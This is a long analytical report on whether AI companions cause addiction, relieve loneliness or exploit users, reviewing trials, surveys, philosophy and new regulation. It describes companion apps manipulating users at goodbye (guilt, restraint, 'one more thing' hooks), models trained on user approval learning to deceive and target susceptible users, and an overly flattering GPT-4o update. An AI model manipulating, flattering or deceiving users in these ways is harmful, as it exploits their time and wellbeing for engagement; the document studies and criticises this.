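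The trial provides much less evidence about addiction. Continued use can't be the test, since someone who does Wordle every morning has a habit, but hardly anyone would call it a disorder. The trial also assigned people to Replika, whereas most users of companions have sought one out or drifted into using one. Severe cases may also be rare. If 2% of new users became addicted, a random group of 65 would contain none of them about 27% of the time (0.98⁶⁵ ≈ 0.27).

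Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, in which people who talked to a chatbot about emotional subjects became more attached to it but not more dependent on it. The two can therefore differ in measurements as well as in theory, at least when researchers ask about them separately.

### What a diagnosis would settle about Ben

Loss of control together with serious impairment is a sensible criterion for severe cases. It covers the person who keeps reinstalling the app and can't find relief anywhere else, but not the boat restorer or a happy couple. To estimate how many companion users meet it, researchers would have to ask a representative sample whether they had tried to cut down and failed, and how much their use had harmed their sleep, work and relationships. They would also have to follow the same people over time.

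Ben meets half of the definition of addiction, because his failure to stop when he means to suggests impaired control. He also sees less of his friends, but if he sleeps well, does his job and still has people to call on, a clinician would probably not find serious impairment, so he may not be addicted. His companion could still be exploiting him, and a user who functions well enough to avoid a diagnosis can lose twenty hours a month for years.

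Addiction doesn't establish exploitation either. Someone could lose control of their use of a free model running on their own computer, with no company obtaining their time, money or data. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), which reports on the study by Shen and colleagues, suggests that chatbot design could be partly to blame. The users in that study mentioned features such as customisation and constant agreement, but their accounts can't show what they would have done without those features. One woman might be unable to stop because her companion pleads with everyone who says goodbye, and another because she has daydreamed compulsively since childhood and can now converse with her daydreams. A clinician could diagnose both women without examining how the companion works, because the criteria for addiction describe the user's condition, whatever caused it.

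## Whether the need is met: loneliness, wellbeing and human contact

An AI companion satisfies a preference for company if it meets the need behind that preference, if the improvement lasts, and if it does better than whatever the person would otherwise have done. Addiction criteria alone can't show this, because a person can become less lonely despite being unable to put the phone down, or meet no criterion for addiction and still be as lonely as on the day they signed up.

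For many users, the need is to be less lonely. Psychologists define loneliness as an unpleasant gap between the social connection people have and the connection they want, so a person can be lonely at a party or content alone in a remote cabin. An AI companion could close that gap by providing connection, but also by teaching the user to want less of it. This second possibility is the problem of adaptive preferences, and it affects how far we should trust a user's own approval of the companion.

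Relief from loneliness can be worth having even if a user has to renew it each evening, just as breakfast is worth eating even though hunger returns every day. The requirement that the improvement lasts should therefore mean that, over months, she is less lonely on the whole than she would otherwise have been, counting both the hours of relief and any damage the habit does to the rest of her life.

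Whether a companion helps a user depends on what she would otherwise have done with the time. An hour with a companion may be better than an hour staring at the ceiling and worse than a phone call to a sister. If she would have called her sister, she has lost something by using the companion, even though she feels better than when she sat down. This is substitution, the use of a companion in place of human contact that would otherwise have happened. The right comparison is with what she would have done, because hardly any use of a companion would pass if compared with the best thing she could have done.

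### Relief within fifteen minutes

The best evidence that companions help comes from experiments by De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In one, people recruited online spent fifteen minutes on a randomly chosen activity and rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
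| Chatting with an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | −6.8 |
| Chatting with a human stranger | 46 | 38.4 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing, with no devices | 58 | 41.2 | +4.9 |

How much the companion helped with loneliness depends on the comparison. It was nearly 12 points better than doing nothing, less than 4 points better than YouTube, and no better than a stranger. About two fifths of its advantage over doing nothing arose because sitting alone without a phone made people lonelier. Its advantage over YouTube could easily be due to chance, since the published test results imply that the 3.7-point gap has a standard error of about 2.4.

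Another 32 people chatted with the AI believing it was human, and their loneliness fell by 9.9 points. But they were the 37% who believed the deception, so they may have differed from the other groups from the start.

To find out why the companion helped, De Freitas and colleagues gave 1,381 people one of three chatbots built on the same language model. The first was a caring companion, the second was an assistant that helped with any topic but offered no emotional replies, and the third was a basic bot that could do only grammar, sums and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and didn't change significantly with the basic bot. People gave the companion 71 out of 100 for making them feel heard, the assistant 25 and the basic bot 12. Feeling heard accounted for more of the difference in loneliness than how competent the chatbot seemed.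 This explanation is plausible but not proven, because varying the chatbots' instructions changed several things at once.

They also ran a week-long experiment in which 314 people had a daily fifteen-minute conversation with a companion and 362 only reported how lonely they felt. Each conversation lowered loneliness by 5.9 points on average. A separate group, asked to imagine such a week, predicted a drop of 4.4 points, so people who have never tried a companion may underestimate the relief it gives.

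But the relief didn't build up from day to day. Loneliness fell by about 0.9 points a day among the people with a companion and by 1.4 points a day among those who only filled in the questionnaire. The researchers suggest that people may have found the daily check-ins themselves supportive. In a later review, De Freitas describes the benefit as immediate but not lasting.

The experiment didn't measure how long the relief lasted after each conversation, and its value depends heavily on that. If a drop of 5.9 points lasted for two of a person's sixteen waking hours, their average loneliness over the day would be only about 0.7 points lower. If the relief lasted until bedtime and helped them sleep, the average might greatly understate its value.

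### A student, a chatbot or a diary

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and their colleagues tested whether the relief turns into a lasting change. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes their trial with 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, each student either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The students completed a standard loneliness questionnaire before the trial and on day 15.

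Only those who texted another student became less lonely. Sam reduced loneliness no more than the one-sentence journal did, although students were in a less negative mood after chatting with it than after writing. But De Freitas reports that in the short experiments, a companion relieved loneliness more than journaling did. The two results are compatible if Sam's effect on loneliness wore off before anyone measured it.

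Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners, so receiving a lot of empathy is evidently not enough for a lasting change. The students showed more empathy to each other than to Sam. Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it, because this makes them feel that they matter. Another, more practical explanation is that a fellow student can invite you to a study group, as Petrova (2026) points out in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*. A third of the students with human partners exchanged contact details to stay in touch.

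The human partners had some advantages that the trial didn't set out to test. They met briefly in person before texting. De Freitas, whose own experiments suggest the opposite of the trial's result, also says it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with, which left little room for improvement. They were also surrounded by other new students, and Dunn acknowledges that companions might help isolated people more, such as some elderly adults.

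In the six-week study of a wellness companion that De Freitas cites, students who used the companion became less lonely than students who received nothing. Companions therefore appear to reduce loneliness more than no intervention does, about as much as writing a sentence in a diary, and less than contact with another first-year student. A company could advertise the first of these results and a critic could quote the last, and both would be accurate.

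Neither the trial by Guingrich and Graziano nor the one by Kirk and colleagues, both described earlier, found a clear effect on loneliness or social health, so they don't settle whether the need is met.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, measured loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use. But as De Freitas notes, the trial had no group without AI. It can therefore show whether some ways of using a chatbot leave people lonelier than others, but not whether those people would have been less lonely without a chatbot.

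We also know little about whether the effects of a short trial last a year. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reports on 114 of the 149 people who had completed a five-week chatbot study. A year later, the study's groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, social connectedness or dependence on AI, but with so few people, the follow-up could have missed moderate differences.

### Lonely people turn to chatbots

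Trials rarely last long enough to show what months of use do, so researchers also follow people who use chatbots by choice. The main difficulty with these studies is reverse causation. If companion users are lonelier than other people, the companion may have made them lonely, or they may have started using it because they were already lonely.

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) reports a survey of 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. The 12% who said they used the service mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing than the others. The gap was about as large as the one between single people and people with partners. It also appeared when the researchers identified companionship use from participants' descriptions of their chatbots, or from the conversations that 237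 of them donated.

Zhang and colleagues found that the wellbeing gap between companionship users and people who used the service mainly for other purposes was wider at high intensity of use. Their coefficients imply that the gap widened because wellbeing rose with intensity among the other users (by 0.30 for each standard deviation) but barely changed among companionship users (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01). Intensive companionship users were therefore no worse off than light ones. People who confided more in their companions did have lower wellbeing, but this may be because people in distress have more to confide.

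People with few close friends and relatives were also somewhat more likely to use the service mainly for companionship. In a model that included the size of people's social networks, but not how intensively they used the service, the coefficient for companionship shrank from −0.48 to −0.22. Part of the apparent effect of companions may therefore come from having few friends. The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) goes further than a survey at one point in time can support. The researchers themselves say that people with low wellbeing may be more likely to seek companionship from chatbots.

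Repeated surveys can show which change came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed adults in four countries for a year. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people answered at least one of the four surveys and 979 answered all of them. In each survey, between 26% and 30% of respondents said they had used chatbots socially in the past four months, such as for regular conversation, companionship or life advice.

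People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to report more social use of chatbots in the next, so at least part of the link runs from loneliness to use. People who increased their use also tended to feel more isolated four months later, but this result depends on a single question about isolation. When Folk and Dunn used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, they still found that disconnected people turned to chatbots, but they did not find that chatbots left people less connected.

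A broad measure may move too slowly to show a change within a few months, or the result for isolation may be a fluke. Chatbot use coming before isolation also doesn't prove that one caused the other. If a man's work gradually becomes more miserable, he might talk to a chatbot in spring and feel isolated by summer without the chatbot causing the isolation. The surveys covered major events such as breakups, but a slow decline like this wouldn't count as one. Folk told 404 Media that he wouldn't call the pattern a "spiral", though he thinks it suggests a feedback loop.

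### Whether companions replace people

If companions do make some people lonelier over time, the most likely reason is substitution. Folk guesses that people talk to an AI instead of a person who would have been more rewarding. De Freitas proposes that users may also give the companion some of the care they would have given other people. The students in Li's trial showed Sam little care, but Sam was only two weeks old and wasn't designed to need any.

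Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, studied whether Character.AI users substituted chatbots for human contact over a longer period. They surveyed 1,182 people, and 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, people who were more engaged with chatbots spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing.

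Both links were weak. One standard deviation more engagement was associated with about 0.15 standard deviations less time with people, which was in turn associated with lower wellbeing, by about 0.15 standard deviations for each standard deviation less time with people. Multiplying the two gives roughly 0.02 standard deviations for the part of the link between engagement and wellbeing that could run through lost human contact. Engagement at the first survey had no significant direct link with wellbeing a year later.

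According to the study's subtitle, sustained companionship "predicts" lower wellbeing through lower human interaction. But the researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, along with engagement and wellbeing. A woman whose friends had moved away, for example, might have spent less time with people first and then more time with her companion. Nearly two thirds of participants dropped out, mostly because they had left the recruitment site. Those who came back had used chatbots less intensively at the start and had lower wellbeing. The researchers adjusted for these differences but couldn't adjust for ones they didn't measure.

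A randomised trial published in November 2026 gives stronger evidence that AI can replace human contact, though it studied AI assistants rather than companions. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen days. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages. Participants used AI mostly for practical purposes. About 84% said productivity was their most frequent use, a fifth had never used AI socially, and about 3% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection.

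People who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The researchers found no significant effect on mood, general wellbeing or working hours.

Some participants said they asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas, where before they would have asked ChatGPT. Practical questions like these may lead to more intimate conversations. Among participants who commented on changes in their social lives, about 8% mentioned asking people instead of ChatGPT, and 19% said they had sought out more interaction. Another 42% noticed little or no change.

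The effect is small. If loneliness follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the two-week group would be less lonely than a randomly chosen person from the one-day group only about 53% of the time. The trial also had weaknesses. Fourteen per cent of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group didn't finish, and about a fifth of the two-week participants who did finish used AI when they weren't supposed to. Everyone knew which group they were in, and people who are giving something up may make a point of seeing friends.

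These results don't transfer directly to companions. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people who were willing to stop using AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded most of those with a strong attachment to a chatbot. Talking to a companion at dinner time may also displace more human contact than using ChatGPT to write emails, though talking to one at three in the morning may displace none. But the trial shows that an AI can displace human contact without anyone intending it or even enjoying the AI's company. If the same happens with companions, users may not notice the loss, and their ratings of the companion won't reflect it.

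### What users say they gain

Many users say their companions have helped them, and average effects are a poor reason to dismiss their accounts. De Freitas and colleagues analysed app reviews and found that about a fifth of Replika's mentioned loneliness. Those reviews averaged 4.7 stars, compared with 4.0 for the rest. Most of the reviewers described relief. One said it felt good to have someone to talk to when there was nobody else.

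The most serious claim, cited by De Freitas, comes from a survey of students who used Replika by Bethanie Maples and colleagues. In it, 3% reported that the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. Even if only one in ten of them is right, that is three users in every thousand, which would matter more than a few points on a loneliness scale. A trial that measured average loneliness would almost certainly miss this effect.

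The figure is also hard to check because users were reporting what would have happened without the app, which nobody can observe. People in a crisis often have several sources of help at once. The survey covered current Replika users, so people who had tried the app and found it useless were less likely to take part. It also couldn't reach anyone who had died, and deaths of companion users have led to lawsuits against Character.AI. The 3% is good evidence that some people experienced a companion as a lifeline, but it doesn't measure how many lives companions save on balance.

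What users write elsewhere can differ from what they say about the product. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identified 3,451 Replika users on Reddit and compared their posts from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. It matched these users with people who posted about other chatbots, voice assistants or neither. Replika users came to write more about relationships, but they also used more language associated with loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

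This doesn't establish that Replika made them worse. The researchers treated a person's first forum post as the start of use, and people may write more about loneliness once they find a forum where others do. Their data also covers 2023, when the removal of erotic role-play upset many users. Matching also can't fully account for when people start using a companion. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* notes that interviewees often turned to companions when they were lonely, grieving or going through a breakup. Someone who downloads Replika in the week after a divorce will probably sound lonelier that year than the year before, whatever effect the app has.

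In those interviews, 18 users described feeling validated, having a safe place to express themselves and gaining confidence with other people. They also described relying on the companion too much and withdrawing from others. Both can be true of the same user, who might sleep better in March because of the companion and see less of her friends by June.

### Who gains and who loses

If a companion is judged by whether it meets a need, isolated people should gain the most, because a person with nobody to call has no human contact for it to replace. There is less evidence for this than we might expect. Zhang and colleagues found that companionship users had lower wellbeing than other users, and that the gap was about the same whether people had many close ties or few. If companions made up for missing friends, the gap should have been smaller among people with few friends. But the survey compared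 different people, and the isolated people who choose a companion may be the ones who were already struggling most. No trial has yet randomly assigned severely isolated people to have a companion or go without.

The depth of a relationship also doesn't show whether it helps. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five profiles, from those who treated it as a useful object to those with an intimate bond. Relatedness, the sense of care, closeness and belonging that a relationship provides, rose steadily from the most detached profile to the most intimate, but loneliness differed little across the profiles.

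People with intimate bonds to AI companions seem to have met a need to feel close to someone, but they still seem to be about as lonely as everyone else. Sahandi and Banks suggest that AI meets immediate relational needs without resolving a wider disconnection from people. That reading is reasonable, but the data would look the same if the most intimate users had started out much lonelier and their companions had reduced their loneliness to the same level as everyone else's.

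Usefulness and intimacy often went together in these relationships, and some people had deep bonds without believing that the AI had a mind. So we can't identify the users who are worse off by looking for those who are deluded about what they are talking to. Heavy use is not a reliable sign either. Sahandi and Banks list an earlier typology of companion users that includes both a "fulfilled dependent" group and a "lonely light" group.

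The person's purpose may be a better guide. Ana uses her companion to prepare for conversations with people, so the more it helps her, the more company she has. A user who wants to avoid such conversations might get equally good replies and end up with less company. In the trial of giving up AI, people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from the break, while how much time they spent on AI each day made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI gradually becomes part of people's routines. If so, trials with new users may underestimate how much AI replaces human contact, because new users haven't yet stopped asking their friends for things.

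### From an average to one person

There is good evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness momentarily, since randomised experiments have found this repeatedly. The evidence that this relief doesn't lead to lasting change is weaker, coming mainly from a one-week study in which the benefit didn't build up and a two-week study of students who weren't very lonely. The year-long surveys make it very likely that loneliness leads people to use companions, and give some reason to think that using them adds to loneliness. One-off surveys show who uses companions but provide little evidence of how companions have affected them.

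Even a perfect trial would not show how a companion affects any one user. The effect on Ben is the difference between how lonely he is with it and how lonely he would have been without it, and we can observe only one of the two. A trial compares groups instead, which gives the average of these differences but not the differences themselves. That average would be zero if companions had no effect on anyone, but also if they made half of their users 10 points less lonely and the other half 10 points lonelier.

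The same applies to small effects. Suppose that giving up a companion reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations on average, as giving up AI assistants did, and that individual effects had a standard deviation of 0.5. Then 58% of users would be less lonely without the companion, but a policy based on the average would be wrong for the 42% who would be lonelier.

Ben's case is easier only because we have assumed that his companion caused him to see less of his friends. The companion may meet his need to calm down after work, but his need for company is unmet. A real user could test the assumption on himself. He could toss a coin at the start of each month to decide whether to use the companion that month, and record how lonely he felt and whom he saw. Each period would have to be long enough for its effects to fade before the next began. People who gave up AI assistants became less lonely,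 and their loneliness hadn't returned two weeks later, so the effects of shorter periods would overlap. He would also need many months, because a friend's wedding or a bout of flu could easily hide the effect in any one of them.

Nobody should try this with users who say a companion is keeping them alive, so their own accounts may be the best evidence anyone will have.

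## Exploitation: what the product does to keep the user

Exploitation is something one party does to another, so we can't detect it by examining Ben alone. We also have to look at what the company behind his companion gets from him and how it gets it.

### Unfair advantage without harm

In 1903 an English court heard the case of a ship in danger whose master had asked a nearby tug for help. The tug's master demanded "£1,000 or no rope", and the ship's master agreed. The court cut the payment to £200, even though nobody had lied and both sides had gained, since paying £1,000 was better than losing the ship.

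The philosopher Alan Wertheimer's 1996 book *Exploitation* covers deals like this one. He defines exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone, which can happen even if that person consents and benefits overall. He proposes judging the terms against the price in a competitive market, where neither side can profit from the other's special difficulty.

A company can exploit Ben without leaving him worse off than if he had never met the companion. Suppose each of his first twenty minutes is worth 3 points more to him than whatever else he would be doing, and each of the next forty is worth 1 point less. He gains 60 points and loses 40, so he is 20 points better off than with no companion. But if the companion had let him go when he said goodnight after twenty minutes, he would have been 60 points better off. If the company profits from the other forty minutes and gets them by having the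 companion plead with him to stay, it is acting much like the tug's master.

A user can also be harmed without being exploited. If a hospital charity offers a free AI companion, and a patient likes it so much that she stops calling her brother, she may be worse off. But if the charity sells no advertising and keeps no data, it has gained nothing at her expense.

Wertheimer's account also covers cases that the working definition of an exploited preference leaves out. Suppose a company notices that a man's wife has just died and charges him $500 for that night's conversation, which comforts him. His preference is satisfied, but the company has exploited him through the price. Ordinary subscriptions are different, since Replika's yearly plans, for example, cost less than $100 and anyone can compare them with other apps. But forty minutes obtained by pleading have no market price, so to judge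 whether that part of the deal is fair, we have to ask how the company obtained them.

### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Persuasion gives people reasons or incentives that they can weigh for themselves, coercion leaves them no acceptable alternative, and manipulation covertly exploits weaknesses in how they make decisions. Susser and colleagues think digital products are especially good at manipulation because they collect data on each user's weaknesses and can adapt to them.

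A companion that begs Ben to stay doesn't fit this neatly, because he can read every word of the plea. Guilt trips between people raise the same problem, since the target often knows what is going on and gives in anyway. One answer is that something is still hidden from Ben. There may be no distress behind the words, and the company may have kept them because they lengthen sessions.

Michael Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022) that manipulation need not be hidden. Manipulators choose a method because it works and don't care whether it shows the other person a good reason to act. This account fits AI companions better than one that requires secrecy. A company that tests two replies to "goodnight" and uses whichever keeps people in the conversation longer can be manipulative in this sense without wishing anyone harm or even reading the replies.

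### Twelve hundred goodbyes

Many users say goodbye to a companion before closing the app. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found a farewell in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three datasets, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. When a user says goodbye, the company learns that they want to leave while there is still time to change their mind.

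The researchers audited six apps to see how companions respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then send a stock farewell. They repeated this 200 times per app, and two people classified the replies. Manipulative replies made up 59% of the total at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.ai and 13.5% at Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The headline figure of 37% is the average without Flourish, and the average across all six apps is 31%.

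The researchers identified six tactics. The percentages are shares of the manipulative replies and add up to more than 100 because some replies used more than one tactic.

- *Premature exit* (34%): the companion protests that the user is leaving too soon.
- *Emotional neglect* (21%): it implies that leaving will hurt it.
- *Emotional pressure to respond* (20%): it presses the user with questions.
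- *Fear of missing out* (16%): it hints at something the user will get by staying.
- *Physical or coercive restraint* (13%): it writes as if the user can't leave without its permission, for example by describing itself grabbing their arm.
- *Ignoring the goodbye* (3%): it carries on as if the user hadn't said it.

These replies came after only four exchanges, so they didn't depend on a long relationship. "Manipulative" is a strong word for some of them. Friends also say "You're leaving already?", and the audit didn't measure how often people reply to a goodbye this way. The researchers chose popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, whereas a user who chooses a jealous vampire may want him to grab their arm.

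The results also don't closely match how the apps earned money. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertising, yet they include the two highest rates and the lowest of the five. Flourish used none of these tactics, which shows that a companion can answer a goodbye without them. It had no adverts or paid extras, which fits the idea that incentives matter, but it also differed from the others in its purpose and characters.

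### What made people stay

The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments, with plans published in advance. (Their abstract mentions four.) In the first, 1,161 people chatted for fifteen minutes with a companion called Jessie, said goodbye when told to, and received one of six replies. They could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In another, 1,137 people only read a user's goodbye to an invented app and the app's reply, then rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The last column below comes from this group.

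| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 15.9 | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Fear of missing out | 97.8 | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Restraint | 63.3 | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Pressure to respond | 55.1 | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Premature exit | 43.1 | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Emotional neglect | 41.7 | 0.93 | 70.0 |

All five tactics kept people longer than a neutral goodbye did. The mildest, in which the companion said it wanted to say one more thing before the user left, was the most effective and didn't make people any more inclined to quit the app. Users may punish a company for a clingy or threatening companion, but they can't be relied on to do so for the tactic that works best.

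The effects are small in absolute terms. The hint of one more thing added 82 seconds on average, and the plea not to abandon the companion, which is closest to what Ben hears each night, added 26. No effect in the experiment came near forty minutes. But the participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and a delay of a minute or two every night would still add up.

We also can't be sure that the tactics overrode anyone's wishes, because the researchers had told participants to say goodbye. Some may have been happy to carry on. But the researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three quarters the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were just being polite, like one who reassured the companion and told it to take care of itself.

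Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In the first experiment, the data pointed to curiosity, mostly after the hint of one more thing, and anger, which led people to write back but did not keep them much longer. The remaining experiment, with 1,160 people, compared that hint with a neutral goodbye after five or fifteen minutes of chat. The length of the chat made no difference. After fifteen minutes, the hint raised curiosity from 52 to 68 points out of 100, while enjoyment stayed at about 57.

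The enjoyment questions, however, asked whether people had thought it would be fun or pleasant to continue. The result therefore shows that the hint kept people talking without making them expect more enjoyment. This is close to wanting without liking, but the researchers didn't ask how much people liked the extra minutes. Someone who stayed out of curiosity might have been glad to hear what came next. But if the companion had nothing in particular to add, the hint used that curiosity without satisfying it, which is an exploited preference on a very small scale.

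### Caregiving capture

De Freitas has since proposed an explanation for why pleas might work better on attached users. People have one motivational system for seeking comfort and another for giving it, and a companion that acts distressed when its user leaves draws on both. By leaving, Ben would give up someone who comforts him and abandon someone who seems to need him. De Freitas calls the second effect "caregiving-system capture". He suspects it most affects older people who have lost the relatives or pets they used to look after, and adolescents, whose social sensitivity develops ahead of their impulse control.

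The experiments with Jessie give this idea little support. The plea was the least effective of the five tactics, and guilt didn't explain why anyone stayed. That may be because people don't feel responsible for a companion they met fifteen minutes earlier. De Freitas makes two predictions that would test the idea properly. If researchers make people more attached to a companion, such as through repeated conversations, its pleas should keep them talking longer. Feeling responsible for the companion should also help explain why some users see less of other people, even after researchers account for how much comfort those users seek from it.

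In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who talked to warm models became more likely to think that AI can be hurt, which gives some reason to take the first prediction seriously. If companions really can be hurt, a plea gives the user a reason to stay, but then the company has built something that suffers whenever the user leaves.

### How a model can learn to do this

This evidence doesn't show that anyone wrote the pleas on purpose, since training could produce them without anyone asking for them. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the pleas come from developers' instructions, from training for engagement, or from the fiction and conversations that models learn from.

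In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users in settings such as therapy and booking travel. The models learned to win approval by manipulation and deception. In one conversation, a model encouraged a recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through his working week. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, a model learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else.

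A made-up example shows why this pays. Suppose honest replies win approval 60% of the time with every user, while manipulative ones win it 90% of the time with the susceptible 2% and 20% of the time with the rest. Manipulating everyone would lower average approval to 21.4%, so training discourages it. Manipulating only the susceptible users gives

0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 60% = 60.6%

Training favours this option because it scores slightly higher than honesty. A company tracking average approval would see a rise of 0.6 points and no sign of a problem.

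Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and having another model filter out bad replies. These measures helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others. Their simulated users were easier to win over than many real people would be.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The episode supports the more general part of the 2024 result, that training on approval can make a model worse for its users, but it doesn't confirm the targeting, because the update flattered people in general.

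On Klenk's account, a company can therefore manipulate people even if none of its employees is manipulative. The manipulation would be hard to excuse once the company knew what its model was doing, and any company can find out by saying goodbye to its product in a few hundred test conversations and reading the replies.

### Is selling intimacy already exploitative?

In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) object to the business itself as well as to particular tactics. They argue that companion companies exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into a commodity. Their title echoes the theorist Lauren Berlant's "cruel optimism", an attachment to something that obstructs what a person hopes to gain from it. On this view, a lonely man who subscribes in search of closeness may become attached to a companion that keeps him from finding it, and the company earns money for as long as he stays.

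But people pay for care all the time. A night nurse who sits with a frightened patient works for wages and may also care very much whether he sleeps. The sociologist Viviana Zelizer argued in *The Purchase of Intimacy* (2005) that people routinely combine money with close relationships without ruining them.

This reply works better for nurses than for AI companions, because a nurse can care about the patient and a companion perhaps can't care about the user. If a user wants somebody to care about him, the company may be selling something it can't supply. Whether that is exploitative depends largely on what the company has led him to believe.

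Paid carers also work under restrictions. A therapist paid by the hour has a financial reason to keep patients for years, but would face a complaint for begging a patient not to end a session. Professional rules let therapists charge for their help but forbid them to use a patient's dependence to sell more of it. Lawmakers have begun to write comparable rules for AI companions.

### What the new laws forbid

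The main rules differ in what they require a regulator to prove.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Who is protected | Main test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China's measures | In force since 15 July 2026 | Under-18s | Does the service offer them a virtual companion or partner? |
| New York's S9051B | Signed on 28 October 2026, in force from 1 January 2027 | Under-18s, and anyone whose age the operator hasn't checked | Does the companion have any of twelve banned features? |
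| EU KIDS Act | Proposed on 17 September 2026 | Minors | Is the design likely to create emotional dependence? |
| Twelve US state laws | Three in force, nine from 2027 | All users, with extra protection for minors in ten states | Does the operator disclose that it is an AI, handle crises and take reasonable precautions? |

China's rule for minors is the simplest. Malay Mail (2026) reports that operators may not offer virtual companions or romantic partners to anyone under 18, so a regulator doesn't have to show that a companion manipulated or harmed a child. The draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 also covered conduct towards adults. It told providers to assess how dependent users had become, suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and not obstruct a user who wanted to leave.

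The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) bans twelve features, including outputs that suggest the companion has human emotions, claim a personal relationship with the user, make emotional appeals, flatter, or encourage secrecy. A companion may not use personal information that the user gave it more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation, and a court can order a company to destroy data it obtained unlawfully and any algorithm trained on that data.

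Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media called New York's chatbot law for kids "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, told Levy that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, so it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins.

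The law would probably cover a companion that told a child it needed them. But the tactic that kept Jessie's users longest doesn't clearly fall under any of the law's twelve features, since a companion can say "I want to say one more thing" without claiming a feeling or a relationship. The law bans optimising engagement only where doing so overrides the companion's safety guardrails. The attorney general can add features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, and might have to do so if companies start using cliffhangers instead of pleas.

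The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, which aims to protect minors from risky digital services and AI systems, would restrict chatbot features based on their effects. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that Article 14 would forbid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", in general chatbots as well as dedicated companions. Providers would have to assess the risks before launch, and all but the smallest would have to keep monitoring them afterwards. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors. As Roeingh describes it, Article 14 is narrower, because it targets dependence rather than companionship itself.

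Article 5 of the EU's AI Act already bans some manipulation, including manipulation of adults. But BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) points out that the ban applies only when the harm is significant, which often excludes psychological harm. A company that left Ben 20 points better off when he could have been 60 points better off might well escape such a rule. Goutbeek (2026), of the European Policy Centre, also considers existing EU rules insufficient and makes three proposals for the planned Digital Fairness Act.

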